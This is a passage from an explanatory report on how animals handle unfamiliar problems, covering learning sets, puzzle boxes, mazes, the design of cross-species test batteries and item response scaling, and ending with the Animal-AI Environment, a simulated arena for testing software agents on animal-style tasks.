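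However, the match between calculated and actual difficulty was shown only in humans and only for letter series, which are all one kind of problem. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave a universal measure of difficulty for future research. Until there is one, researchers could choose several plausible measures before testing and check whether an animal's generality stays roughly the same under all of them.

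## Which animal experiments test how subjects handle problems they have not met before?

A problem stops being new once an animal has solved it, so experimenters have mostly either changed the problem as soon as the animal learned it or offered several problems at once and let the animal choose.

### Learning to learn

In 1949, the American psychologist Harry Harlow described an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, such as a cube and a cylinder. The food was always under the same object, whether that object stood on the left or the right. After a number of trials, Harlow replaced both objects with a new pair. Eight monkeys worked through 344 pairs. According to *Structure learning in action*, Harlow thought most animal experiments treated learning as an isolated episode, whereas everyday learning builds on experience with many tasks.

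On the first trial with a new pair of objects, the monkey can only guess. If it finds food, it should choose the same object again; otherwise it should switch. A monkey that has learned this rule will be right from the second trial onwards. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports about 65% success on the second trial for early pairs, and *Structure learning in action* reports more than 95% for later ones. If the monkeys applied the rule to some pairs and guessed on the rest, they were using it on about 30% of the early pairs and at least 90% of the later ones. Harlow used the term "learning set" for this acquired readiness to learn.

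How species rank on learning sets can depend on which sense the task uses. Rats that worked on similar pairs of objects reached only about 75% correct on trials 2 to 10, even after 78 pairs. Their second-trial score was probably lower still, because that average includes ordinary learning within each pair. When other researchers used smells instead of objects, rats improved much faster and rivalled the monkeys, which removed most of the apparent difference in intelligence.

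The form of a stimulus can affect how quickly animals learn, even when they use the same sense. In *Does Presentation Format Influence Visual Size Discrimination in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, capuchins took about 35 trials to learn a size discrimination with pieces of food, 118 with objects and 329 with images. Pigeons learned little when they had to pick the odd colour out of three, but learned very quickly when they had to pick it out of 25. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* suggests that the odd one stands out better against a larger background. A ranking of species based on one version of either task could therefore change with another version.

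Harlow's method covers only a narrow kind of novelty, because each pair of objects is new but the same rule solves every pair. A monkey that finishes all 344 pairs has shown that it can extract a rule from experience and use it immediately. The experiment does not test how the monkey would handle a problem that needed a different rule.

### Reversals and rules that transfer

In serial reversal learning, an animal chooses between the same two objects throughout, and the experimenter repeatedly switches which one is rewarded. An animal that cannot predict the switch will make at least one mistake each time. If it makes fewer mistakes before adjusting as the switches continue, it has learned something about the switching itself. In early experiments, Bitterman found this improvement in rats but not in fish, although later experiments showed it in goldfish too.

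An animal can improve across reversals without thinking flexibly. There are only two possible arrangements, so with enough practice it can learn a habit for each and switch habits after one mistake. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* for another kind of decision task with few arrangements. They had already found direct evidence of a similar strategy in mice.

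Researchers can test whether a rule transfers to new material, where memorised answers are less useful. *Matching based on biological categories* tested whether orangutans and a gorilla could match photographs of animals by category. One ape took 140 trials to perform above chance, while two others needed 20. The apes did as well on new pairings of photographs as on familiar ones, so they were probably not just memorising the pairs.

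Pigeons tend to be wary of new stimuli and may do badly in tests for that reason. One experiment avoided this problem by using familiar colours in new combinations. Some pigeons had to choose the colour that matched a sample, and others had to choose the colour that did not. During training, each sample always appeared with the same non-matching colour. The researchers then replaced one of the two choices with a familiar colour that had never appeared with that sample. Replacing the non-matching colour lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the matching colour lowered it sharply, even among birds that had learned to avoid the match.

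If those birds had memorised which colour to choose for each sample, replacing the correct colour should have disrupted their choices more. Instead, they seem to have looked for the match and avoided it. But there were only four colours, so a bird could have learned four separate rules, such as avoiding red after a red sample. The result is therefore stronger evidence that pigeons noticed sameness than that they could apply the idea to any new colour. Sol and colleagues add that pigeons can master surprisingly complex tasks, but need more trials than crows and generalise less successfully to other problems.

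### Boxes with several solutions

The multi-access box gives animals more room for invention than a choice between two colours. In *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use*, Auersperg, von Bayern and colleagues (2011) put food in the middle of a transparent box. Birds could get it in four ways: pulling a string, opening a window by its hook, pushing a ball through an opening or poking the food out with a stick. Once a bird had succeeded with one method eight times in a row, or nine times out of ten, the experimenters blocked that method.

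Researchers tested six kea, a New Zealand parrot not known to use tools in the wild, and five New Caledonian crows, which make and use stick tools, on a box that could be solved using a string, a window, a ball or a stick. One crow never approached the box and dropped out. In the first session, the kea found an average of 2.3 solutions and the crows 0.75. Every remaining bird mastered the string first. All six kea then mastered the window and the ball, but only one mastered the stick. Three crows mastered the stick, two of them went on to master the ball, and one of those also mastered the window.

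A kea's curved beak makes it hard to hold a stick straight, so Kermit, the kea that used the stick, held it sideways, pressed one end against the opening and steadied it with his foot. He then moved his beak to the other end and pushed the stick in. A two-cup task could not have revealed this unusual solution. The crow that learned to open the window kept using a stick to push the food out, even though she could have reached in with her head.

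One bird of each species mastered all four methods, so the box does not support a simple ranking. The kea switched methods faster, but they also handled the box more, while the crows were wary of it. The four methods were also not equally new, since both species were already familiar with strings. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that 11 of 14 captive Amazon parrots found the string solution in a similar box. The number of solutions a bird finds therefore depends partly on which methods the designer included.

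Other researchers have adapted the method to fieldwork. *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* describes a box with 24 doors and four kinds of latch, which the researchers used because they could not block solutions for individual wild raccoons. They recorded how many kinds of latch each raccoon opened and in what order. *Innovative problem-solving in wild hyenas is reliable across time and contexts* used a box with four different doors. Consistently opening different doors is better evidence of a lasting ability to find solutions than repeatedly opening the same door, which may only show that a hyena has learned how that door works.

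There is also some evidence that training on reversal tests transfers to puzzle boxes. In 2023, Corina Logan's team gave some great-tailed grackles repeated reversals with coloured tubes. These birds later found more solutions on a multi-access box, and switched between them faster, than grackles without that training. This is more informative than a correlation because the researchers changed the birds' experience and saw an effect on a very different task.

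In *The effects of social and foraging experiences across cognitive domains*, Pardo-Sanchez, Vi and colleagues (2026) tested 51 paper wasps that had grown up free to forage, confined to their nests or isolated. Each wasp had ten minutes to escape from a box with doors that it had to push, pull or slide. After it escaped three times through one door, the researchers taped that door shut. Foraging wasps opened more doors than wasps confined to their nests, but the groups did not differ significantly on a colour reversal task.

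Pardo-Sanchez and colleagues conclude that different aspects of cognition develop independently. But with about 17 wasps per group, the reversal test could have missed a modest difference. Foraging wasps may also have been better at the box because flying and hunting had made them stronger or more skilful. The isolated wasps did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so it is harder to say what foraging itself contributed.

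### Twenty problems at once

The multi-access box contains one piece of food, so each success ends the trial. In *Using an Innovation Arena to compare wild-caught and laboratory Goffin’s cockatoos*, Rössler, Mioduszewska and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how quickly birds keep finding solutions, so they arranged 20 transparent boxes in a semicircle, each with its own piece of food and a different mechanism. The birds could try the boxes in any order, and the tasks included pushing a seesaw, pulling out a drawer and biting through paper.

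Each session lasted 20 minutes, and the researchers rearranged the boxes between sessions. They stopped testing a bird after five sessions without solving a new task, or ten if it had not solved any. This rule gives slow starters more chance than a single trial would, while the time limit still lets researchers compare rates.

Rössler and colleagues tested 11 laboratory-raised cockatoos and eight caught in the wild. Ten of the laboratory birds readily worked on the tasks, compared with three of the wild-caught ones. Among these motivated birds, the two groups found similar numbers of solutions at similar rates. They conclude that long-term captivity affected the birds' motivation but not their ability to solve technical problems.

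The evidence for equal ability is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Only three motivated birds represented the wild-caught group, and after adjusting for motivation, the laboratory birds' odds of solving a task could plausibly have been from 0.3 to 3.2 times those of the wild-caught birds. The measure of motivation also included how often a bird touched tasks it had already solved, which depends partly on its ability to solve them. Adjusting for motivation may therefore have removed part of any real difference in ability.

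The birds often used inventive methods, such as getting past the paper by shredding it, pulling it out from the side or removing the clips that held it. Some laboratory birds opened a door by taking out its hinges instead of unbending a wire, as intended. But a new task can still resemble something the animal has done before. Pressing a button was the fourth-easiest task for laboratory birds and the eleventh-easiest for wild-caught ones, probably because the laboratory birds had pushed food with sticks in earlier experiments.

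### Locks in sequence

A lockbox has several mechanisms that block one another, so an animal must open them in the right order. *Challenges and advanced concepts for the assessment of learning and memory function* traces the idea back to Thorndike's puzzle boxes for cats. *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* explains that a sequence is harder to learn through reward alone because only the last action brings food. At first, the animal has no reward to guide it through the earlier actions.

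*Mouse Lockbox Dataset* (Reiske, Boon and colleagues, 2025) describes 12 mice that worked on a lever, a stick, a ball and a sliding door. Each mouse first had up to 30 minutes with a box that combined all four. It then had 11 trials with each mechanism on its own, followed by five more with the combined box. The mice worked for an oat flake and always had ordinary food available, so extreme hunger did not drive them.

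Researchers can test a mouse on the whole problem, let it practise the parts, and then test it on the whole problem again. If the mouse improves, it could have put the parts together by reasoning, or it could have improved because it was more familiar with the situation and the reward. A comparison group that spent the same time with unrelated objects would help separate these explanations.

Open-ended behaviour is also harder to score than a choice between two cups. People took roughly 6 to 11 times a video's length to label it. Two observers usually agreed about whether a mouse was near a mechanism but often disagreed about biting. The team's software came close to human agreement on nearness but did much worse on touching and biting. Researchers who want to know how an animal opened a lock, and not just whether it did, still need people to do some of the labelling.

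In *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos*, Baum, Rössler and colleagues (2024) added an unfamiliar lock to a sequence and recorded three birds from their first encounter until they could solve it reliably. They analysed the birds' engagement separately from other influences on behaviour. Three birds are too few to describe a species, but such records can show whether an animal is slow because it has lost interest or because it is trying the wrong thing.

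### Mazes without a training schedule

Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and left the mouse alone for seven hours. In most laboratory tests, by contrast, the experimenter decides when each trial starts. For ten mildly thirsty mice, one dead end provided a drop of water at most once every 90 seconds.

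All ten mice found the water within about 33 minutes. The direct route required six correct decisions, each among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would take it about once in 729 attempts (3⁶). The rate of wrong turns fell by about 63% for every ten rewards, and late in the night the mice took the direct route about three-quarters of the time.

The mice could have been following their own scent to the water. To check, the researchers rotated the maze half a turn after four mice had learned the route, so any scent trail would have led to the wrong place. Three went to the correct place without visiting the wrong one, and the fourth visited the wrong place once before finding the water.

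At least five of the ten thirsty mice also improved suddenly. After about 35 minutes in the maze, one mouse that was already collecting water regularly became five times as likely to take long, direct routes to it. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such changes reflect sudden insight. The timing is consistent with insight, but a sudden improvement does not show what the mouse understood. At least when the mice were exploring, simple rules about which way to turn next, with no memory of the whole maze, largely explained their movements.

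Mice become familiar with a single maze within hours, so Pereira and colleagues built one from 36 towers and removable walkways, which let them change the layout. A light marked a randomly chosen tower where the mouse could get water, and the next trial began from wherever the mouse was. At many junctions the shortest route led away from the light, so the mouse's choice there tested whether it knew the layout.

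Eight mice worked through four maze layouts. On their first day in the first complex layout, they chose the shorter route only slightly more often than chance. In the next two, they chose it much more often than chance from the first day. They may have learned how to learn a maze, much as Harlow's monkeys learned how to learn about objects. But each day included many trials, so these results do not show what the mice did when a layout was completely new. The researchers had taught the mice beforehand that a light meant water, which took 11 days in a pilot group.

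In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) used another maze that they could rearrange. Untrained mice learned a complex route after a few rewards and generalised to similar problems within hours. Mutant mice that lacked both the neocortex and the hippocampus, which scientists often credit with rapid learning and generalisation, did the same, but they learned later, mainly because they explored less efficiently.

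A mouse's success in a new maze may not be a sign of general intelligence. Mice are burrowing animals, and they may have an efficient system for learning routes that does not help with other problems. To rule this out, researchers would need to test whether mice that adapt quickly to new mazes also adapt quickly to new locks or new rules about smells.

### Tests on screens

Computers make it easier to present new problems and let animals decide when to work. In France, Joël Fagot's team put touchscreens in booths beside a baboon enclosure. The baboons can enter whenever they like, and the computer identifies each animal by a microchip in its arm. Researchers can collect many trials without separating an animal from its group, but an animal that rarely visits provides little data.

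Most touchscreen tasks offer a fixed set of choices, but virtual environments give the animal more freedom. In 2022, Matthias Allritz's team let six captive chimpanzees move through a simulated outdoor scene by touching a screen. The chimpanzees learned to approach a landmark where they could find fruit, and their routes became more efficient. They also found the landmark from new starting points and went to a different one when necessary.

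A virtual scene can be much larger than an enclosure, and researchers can change it without building anything. Software such as the Animal-AI Environment offers the same advantages for testing machines. But the chimpanzees had to learn the controls, and they could see the scene but not smell it or feel themselves moving through it. Capuchins took about nine times as many trials to learn a size discrimination with images as with food, so an animal that fails on a screen may have trouble with the screen rather than the problem.

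None of these designs leaves everything open:

| Design | What the animal decides | What the experimenter fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning sets, reversals and rule transfer | Which option to choose | Goal, possible responses, order of problems |
| Multi-access box | Which solution to try and how | Goal, available solutions, when to block one |
| Innovation Arena | Order, method and time spent on each task | Goal, the 20 tasks, session length |
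| Lockbox | How to work each mechanism | Goal, order in which locks open, time limit |
| Freely accessible labyrinth | When to enter, where to go, how long to stay | Layout and location of water |
| Maze with marked goals | Route and pace | Goal, layout, prior training |
| Virtual environment | Route | Goal, controls, what the animal sees |

The animal's goal in these experiments is usually food or water. A second group of ten mice in Rosenberg's labyrinth was an exception, because they had water in their cages and got none in the maze. Apart from one mouse that hardly went in, they still spent 44% of their time in the maze, almost as much as the thirsty mice. Researchers can study how such animals explore, but it is harder to say whether an animal has succeeded when nobody knows its goal.

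### Persistence, boldness and variety of movement

An animal may open more boxes because it works longer, is less afraid or tries more movements. Hubbard and McCowan (2025), in *Innovation, Inhibition and Flexibility in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, describe persistence as perhaps the most common predictor of success on multi-access boxes and cite evidence from hyenas, elephants, raccoons and several other species.

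One experiment tested 50 female macaques on a box with three doors, each of which was locked after a monkey had learned to open it. Of the 47 that passed the warm-up, 17 learned to open one door reliably, nine learned a second and six learned all three. Monkeys that tried more varied actions opened more doors. Those that worked longer also tried more varied actions, so persistence may have helped indirectly.

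Part of the link between opening doors and variety of actions came from the scoring. The 19 actions counted included lifting, sliding and twisting the latches and pulling the doors open, so a monkey that opened a door automatically scored higher for variety. A fairer test would count only actions before the first success and leave out those that open a door.

Fear of the box did not predict success. Monkeys that observers had rated as more nervous in infancy opened more doors as adults, which counts against boldness as a general explanation. The number of mistakes on locked doors and the time spent on them did not predict success either. Researchers often treat persistence with a locked door as a failure of inhibitory control, so this result casts some doubt on that interpretation. But only 17 monkeys reached the locked-door stage, and results from other species are mixed.

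*Seizing opportunities* (Rössler, O'Hara and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on boldness in the Innovation Arena. The study measured how long 11 laboratory cockatoos took to eat beside nine unfamiliar objects. Some birds were consistently more fearful than others, but fear predicted neither their motivation nor their success in the arena. Before the test, each bird had to take food from all 20 boxes, with no puzzles inside, within ten minutes in three consecutive sessions. This preparation made the comparison fairer by reducing fear, but it also meant that the test could not measure the birds' first reaction to something new, which may determine whether an animal ever discovers a solution in the wild.

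Exploration can also be part of solving a problem. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, mice that explored a maze more at first needed fewer days to learn it. *Function and flexibility of object exploration in kea and New Caledonian crows* found that the time birds spent exploring objects did not predict how well they did on later tests with those objects. However, few birds succeeded, so the study had little chance of finding a link.

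Experiments that change what animals have learned could answer the question better than correlations. *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice* describes how researchers gave every group of mice oat flakes to get them used to the reward, then trained one group on lockboxes. If mice trained this way did better on an unfamiliar lock than untrained mice, without spending longer on it, persistence would be unlikely to explain the difference. The trained mice might have learned something general about locks, or only become more skilful with their paws and teeth.

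Harlow's measure largely avoids this problem because it allows only two responses, so a monkey cannot improve its second choice by working longer or trying more movements. A multi-access box, by contrast, lets an animal invent a method, as Kermit did with the stick, but that freedom means persistence and skilful movement also improve its results. Researchers could give both tests to the same animals and check whether those that learn new rules quickly also need fewer attempts to open each new lock.

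## What would a flexible cross-species battery require in practice?

Nobody has yet built a battery that tests how several distantly related species handle unfamiliar problems and puts their scores on one scale. Most experiments with unfamiliar problems use one or two species and one kind of apparatus. But researchers have proposed most of the parts such a battery would need, and some are already in use.

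### The requirements

The basic unit would be a task family, a set of problems that share a rule but look, sound or smell different. Harlow's pairs of objects are one example. Researchers need many variants because one says little about an individual. The reliability of an average over n variants is

nr/(1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the typical correlation between two variants. If r is 0.16, as it was for the pheasants' two colour reversals, it takes 21 variants to reach a reliability of 0.8. At 50 trials each, as in the pheasant study, that is 1,050 trials to measure one ability.

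Some variants must be held out, meaning that neither the animals nor their trainers see them until the test. Animal experiments often use new stimuli, but the same laboratory usually does the training and the testing, so the trainers know what the test will contain. A group of laboratories could avoid this by having a coordinator release the test variants after training ends.

Animals also need to learn how the apparatus works before they start learning the rule. Schubiger and colleagues say a comparison is fair only if every animal can perceive the stimuli, handle the apparatus and stay motivated enough to pay attention. Even a test for one species may need adapting. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind and most females are not, so researchers have used yellow and blue stimuli, or black and white ones.

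The battery also needs several tasks for each ability. Völter and colleagues recommend checking the animals' mistakes first, then the consistency of their scores, and only then whether scores agree across tasks. Researchers have to repeat the check of mistakes in each species. Völter and colleagues also suggest trying several levels of difficulty from the start, so that later tests are neither too easy nor too hard.

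Finally, the battery should score how fast an animal learns as well as whether it succeeds. van Horik and colleagues fitted a curve to each pheasant's choices and calculated the trial, X, at which it had an 80% chance of being right:

X = (ln 4 − b₀)/b₁

b₀ describes the bird's starting performance and b₁ how quickly it improved. A bird that starts at 50% (b₀ = 0) with b₁ = 0.05 reaches the target level after about 28 trials. But every pheasant had 50 trials before the reversal, however well it had learned the first rule, so its reversal score partly reflected that earlier learning. Schubiger and colleagues favour the Transfer Index, which compares performance before and after a reversal, once all animals have reached the same standard. They found only one test battery that had used it.

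| Requirement | Already in use | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task families with many variants | Harlow's object pairs, rearranged mazes | The same families in distantly related species |
| Held-out variants | New stimuli in transfer tests | Trainers who do not know the test |
| Separate apparatus training | Practice with open boxes before the Innovation Arena | A shared standard for how much to give |
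| Several tasks per construct | Nine-task battery for chimpanzees and children | Tasks for one ability that agree with each other |
| Controls for shortcuts | Shaken-cup experiments | Controls checked in every species |
| Scores for learning speed | Trials to 80% correct, Transfer Index | The same learning standard across species |

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

If animals take different variants, their scores have to allow for how hard each variant was. Designers of human tests do this with item response theory, in which an item is a single problem. Its basic formula is

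P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a subject solves the item, θ (theta) is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply success depends on ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. If a is 1, a subject one unit more able than that has a 73% chance, and a subject one unit less able has 27%. If a subject can guess correctly with probability c, the formula becomes

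P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Once researchers know a, b and c for each item, they can compare two animals that solved different problems.

Researchers can also use adaptive testing, choosing each item according to how the animal has done so far. If the animal can't solve an item by guessing, the item provides a²P(1 − P) units of information about ability, where a is how sharply the item discriminates between ability levels and P is the animal's chance of solving it. An item is therefore most informative when that chance is even. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1, reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 items matched exactly to the animal's ability, or 89 items that are three units too easy.

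Guessing makes the test longer. A test that needs 16 matched items without guessing needs 48 if the animal chooses between two cups, and 20 if it chooses among nine. The animal also fails about half of the matched items, so it may give up. Using items that it should solve 80% of the time may be worthwhile, although without guessing this would raise the number needed from 16 to 25.

This method is hard to use with animals for two reasons. Estimating a and b usually takes hundreds of subjects, far more than most animal studies have. The basic formula also assumes that ability stays the same during the test, but an animal that works out a rule on one item will do better on the next. Researchers would have to let θ rise with practice and estimate each animal's starting level and rate of learning separately.

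### Does an item work the same way in two species?

Species can share a scale only if the test has measurement invariance. In item response theory, this means that each item has the same discrimination (a), difficulty (b) and guessing parameter (c) in every group. Researchers can look for violations, called differential item functioning, by matching subjects on ability, estimated from the other items, and comparing their success on the item. Suppose rats solve an item 50% of the time and crows of equal ability solve it 27% of the time. With a = 1 and no guessing, the item is one unit harder for crows.

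To match subjects from different species, researchers first need a common scale of ability. Ability has no natural zero, so adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. If researchers analyse each species separately, each species' scale has its own zero. They can connect the scales with anchor items, which they assume are equally difficult for both species.

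The following invented difficulties show what can go wrong. The average ability within each species is set to 0.

| Item | Difficulty for rats | Difficulty for octopuses |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 |

If A, B and C are the anchors, octopuses are one unit less able than rats, and D is unusually easy for them. If D is the anchor, the two species are equally able, and A, B and C are unfairly hard for octopuses. Both accounts predict the same answers. A, B and C aren't necessarily fairer because there are more of them, since all three could require a movement that octopuses find awkward. If every item were one unit too hard for octopuses, they would appear less able in the analysis, with no sign that the items were biased.

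Statistical tests can therefore detect bias that varies between items, but not bias that affects all of them equally. Researchers need evidence from outside the scores to justify an anchor item. They can test chimpanzees and bonobos with the same cups and have good reason to expect similar demands on the eyes and hands, but they cannot present the same item to both rats and octopuses.

Invariance can fail even among humans, who have far more in common with each other than a rat has with an octopus. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (Fox and Mitchum, 2014) compared people of the same age from different generations and found violations on series-completion tests.

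Some comparisons do not need anchors. For example, researchers can test whether a delay lowers success in both species, or whether both improve when they meet new variants of a familiar rule. Such results can show similar patterns of learning, but not which species is more able.

### One rule for a crow, a rat and an octopus

In a hypothetical task family with an oddity rule, two of three signals are the same, and the food is with the one that differs. The animal has to discover the rule for itself.

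| | Crow | Rat | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Patterns on lids | Smells in cups of sand | Textures on plugs |
| Action | Lift a lid | Dig | Pull out a plug |
| Possible shortcut | Watching the experimenter | Smelling the food | Tasting traces left on a plug |
| Control | Hide the experimenter | Put food out of reach in every cup | Use clean plugs on every trial |

Each new variant uses two new signals, such as stripes and dots. Either can be the odd one, in any of three positions, which makes six displays. An animal could memorise all six in 20 trials, so its first choice with each new variant is the best evidence that it has learned the rule. With five variants, there are four such choices after the first variant. An animal that guesses will get all four right about 1% of the time and at least three right 11%.

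The rule is the same for all three animals, but the problem may be harder for some than for others. The crow can see all the patterns at once, while the rat has to sniff one cup after another and remember the smells. The octopus can touch several plugs with different arms, and it is unclear whether this is more like the crow's situation or the rat's. Researchers could cover the patterns with flaps so that the crow has to look at them one at a time. They could also use only signals that each animal has already shown it can tell apart. These changes would make the family a more plausible anchor, but they would not prove that it is one.

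A full battery would need several families. With invented but modest numbers, each animal would complete

6 families × 5 variants × 10 trials × 2 sessions = 600 test trials

where each variant takes two sessions of ten trials. Apparatus training at 40 trials per family adds 240, for a total of 840. The next table assumes 84 animals per species, the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and a laboratory that can test six at a time. The daily rates are invented too.

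| | Crow | Rat | Octopus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials per day | 20 | 40 | 8 |
| Testing days per animal | 42 | 21 | 105 |
| Testing days for 84 animals | 588 | 294 | 1,470 |

Testing the octopuses would take one laboratory about four years, even if it ran tests every day. Many octopuses live for only a year or two, so their abilities might also change with age during a 105-day battery.

Real animals also drop out. If they finished at the pheasants' rate of 31 in 200, researchers would need to start with about 540 animals to end up with 84. They would probably need more, because this battery is almost three times as long as the pheasants'.

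Giving each animal only three of the six families would halve its workload to 420 trials. But if researchers used every combination of three equally often, only a fifth of the animals would take any particular pair of families, so they would need 420 animals per species to have 84 for each correlation. The total number of trials per species would rise from 70,560 to 176,400.

### Sharing the work between laboratories

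Few laboratories could run a cross-species battery alone. *Comparative Cognition Needs Big Team Science* (Alessandroni, Altschul and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews of studies that had tested just 68 of more than 500 primate species and 141 of more than 10,000 bird species. Only 19% of the primate studies and 10.9% of the bird studies included more than one species.

The consortium ManyPrimates has shown that laboratories can pool their animals. In *The Evolution of Primate Short-Term Memory* (ManyPrimates, Aguenounon and colleagues, 2022), 421 primates of 41 species at 29 sites watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups, then chose a cup immediately or after 15 or 30 seconds. Apes did best, followed by African and Asian monkeys, then American monkeys and lemurs and their close relatives. Closely related species tended to have similar scores.

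Samples still averaged only about ten animals per species, which may have hidden other patterns. van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* and found that species with larger brains did better. The relationship became stronger as they removed species with small samples. They take this as a sign that the task depends on domain-general processes. That is possible, but one memory task cannot show that the same species would also do better on other kinds of problem.

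A cross-species battery must also separate differences between species from differences between laboratories. *Big-team science reveals that patterns of inhibitory control variation in teleost fishes* (Prétôt, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar project, which tested 444 fish of 22 species with a standardised method. Scores varied markedly between species, but close relatives resembled each other only weakly. Within the same species, scores also differed between research groups. If one group tested only guppies and another only wrasse, nobody could tell whether a difference in scores came from the species or the laboratory. Each species should therefore be tested in at least two laboratories, and each laboratory should test more than one species where possible.

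Laboratories also have to agree on a procedure. *Flexible behavior or flexible methods?*, a review of 206 reversal-learning studies published from 2014 to 2023, found that 99% covered a single broad group of animals, such as birds or rodents. Researchers held humans to the strictest learning standards. Studies of primates often used several reversals, but nearly all studies of fish, invertebrates, amphibians and reptiles used just one, so they could not test whether an animal gets better at reversals.

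The consortium ManyManys wants to fix this with a shared reversal-learning protocol for any species. Its leaders invited laboratories to a public launch in June 2026, with data collection to follow (*MM1 study kickoff flyer*, Alessandroni and Prétôt, 2026). ManyManys' *MM1* fundraising page shows only about $13,700 raised, so participating laboratories will presumably have to cover most of their own costs.

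Alessandroni and colleagues describe a choice between giving every species nearly the same procedure and adapting it to each one. A consortium could run both versions with the same species and measure how much the choice affects the results. But ManyPrimates and the fish project each tested a single ability, and ManyManys is starting with one. A battery with six task families would be a much bigger undertaking.

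### Automation and animal welfare

Computers could run many of the choice tasks, pick the next item in an adaptive test and let experimenters stay out of sight. However, automation saves researchers more time than it saves the animals, and people would still need to label some of the behaviour in open-ended puzzles such as lockboxes.

Animal welfare limits what researchers can do to get complete data. Making animals hungrier or preventing them from leaving could reduce dropouts, but both can cause stress, which can change the scores. Schubiger and colleagues describe a gentler approach, in which experimenters ended a session if a marmoset stayed agitated. In another study, marmosets and squirrel monkeys that needed extra time did as well as those that were consistently motivated. A battery should therefore schedule extra time for slow participants instead of excluding them.

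Alessandroni and colleagues argue that pooling can improve welfare because one well-planned study can replace several that are too small to be conclusive. This is a good reason to coordinate, although the shortened battery above shows that testing each animal less can require testing many more animals.

### Does training make the battery narrow again?

A battery is supposed to measure how animals handle new problems, but hundreds of training trials may make them specialists at taking tests. Many research animals already have a lot of experience with tests. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, 2026) describes a dataset from 150 studies of 81 great apes in Leipzig. The average ape took part in almost 40 of the studies, and one took part in 122. A problem that is new to such an ape may still resemble many it has seen.

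The best reply is to separate learning the apparatus from learning the rule. The rat can practise digging in unscented sand, with food in every cup, before it starts learning the oddity rule. Researchers can hold out whole task families as well as variants. If training on five families only teaches an animal to solve those five, it should gain no advantage on a sixth with a different rule and apparatus.

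Researchers can measure any remaining effect of training by randomly assigning some animals to practise on other families of problems and others to spend the same time with unrelated objects. If practice raises scores on the held-out family, it has taught the animals something broader than the training problems. Grackles improved on a puzzle box after reversal training, which suggests that this can happen. If it does, researchers could not fairly compare trained crows with untrained rats.

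*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) found that practice effects were small when people repeated a battery, and that the relationships between their test scores stayed largely the same. Researchers need to repeat this check with animals, which have to learn the task through practice instead of following instructions. Even then, the scores would describe how flexible animals are after a particular kind of training, and the animals might respond differently to a new problem in the wild.

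### Can any choice of task families be neutral?

The other objection is that people choose the families. Gogola (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, argues that research centred on human cognition has given a narrow and potentially biased picture of intelligence, and Bräuer and colleagues agree. Replacing the oddity rule with a problem about smells would not make the battery neutral, since it would favour different species.

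No list is neutral, as the objection says, but researchers can check whether a conclusion depends on the list. They could ask specialists in each species to nominate task families before testing begins, then give every family to every species. ManyPrimates has already issued a similar open invitation, asking outside researchers to propose which social and ecological traits would predict primate memory.

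If crows beat rats on both the families nominated by crow specialists and those nominated by rat specialists, the result would be hard to attribute to a list that favoured crows. If each species did better on its own specialists' families, researchers should report the two results separately and not rank the species. They could also repeat the analysis with different combinations of families, as van Horik and colleagues did when they tried all 84 sets of six pheasant tasks.

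This would still leave some human influence, because people would have thought of every nominated problem. It would also leave the anchor problem unsolved, since crows could do better than rats on both lists if digging in sand were harder for rats than lifting lids is for crows. Researchers could test that explanation by varying the actions and signals within each species and checking whether the crows still did better.

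## What happens when machines take tests designed for animals?

Computer programs do not get hungry or grow old during a long series of tests, and test designers can hide the problems from the people who train the programs. In 2019, researchers in London, Cambridge and Valencia released a simulated arena where anyone could recreate animal experiments for software. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) that AI systems had beaten people at games such as Go, but developers usually tested them on problems almost identical to those used in training.

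### A laboratory made of software

The arena is a fenced square, 40 units on each side. The agent (the program taking the test) controls a ball one unit wide, which can move forwards or backwards and turn left or right but cannot jump or hold anything. The agent receives the ball's speed and an image from the ball's position. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and pushable blocks. Some of the walls and tunnels are transparent, so researchers can build a version of the cylinder task.

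Green and yellow balls serve as food. Red balls and red areas of floor cost points and end the trial. Points also drain away with time, to imitate the urgency of a hungry animal. If an agent collects food worth v points after t of the T steps allowed, its score is

v − t/T

so food worth 1 point is worth only 0.5 to an agent that takes half the available time.

Beyret and colleagues point out that animal experiments rely on some abilities and drives that animals already have. A rat in a maze already walks, recognises shapes and wants food, but a new program does none of this. They therefore also supplied a practice arena where agents could learn how the objects behave.

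### A hidden-object test, rebuilt

In the classic test of object permanence, an experimenter hides a reward under one of several cups while the subject watches, and the subject then chooses a cup. Researchers have given versions of this test to infants, monkeys, apes and parrots. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated version in which the agent cannot move while a green ball drops behind a blue wall. The agent must then retrieve the ball. An agent that reacts only to what it can see has no reason to go behind the wall.

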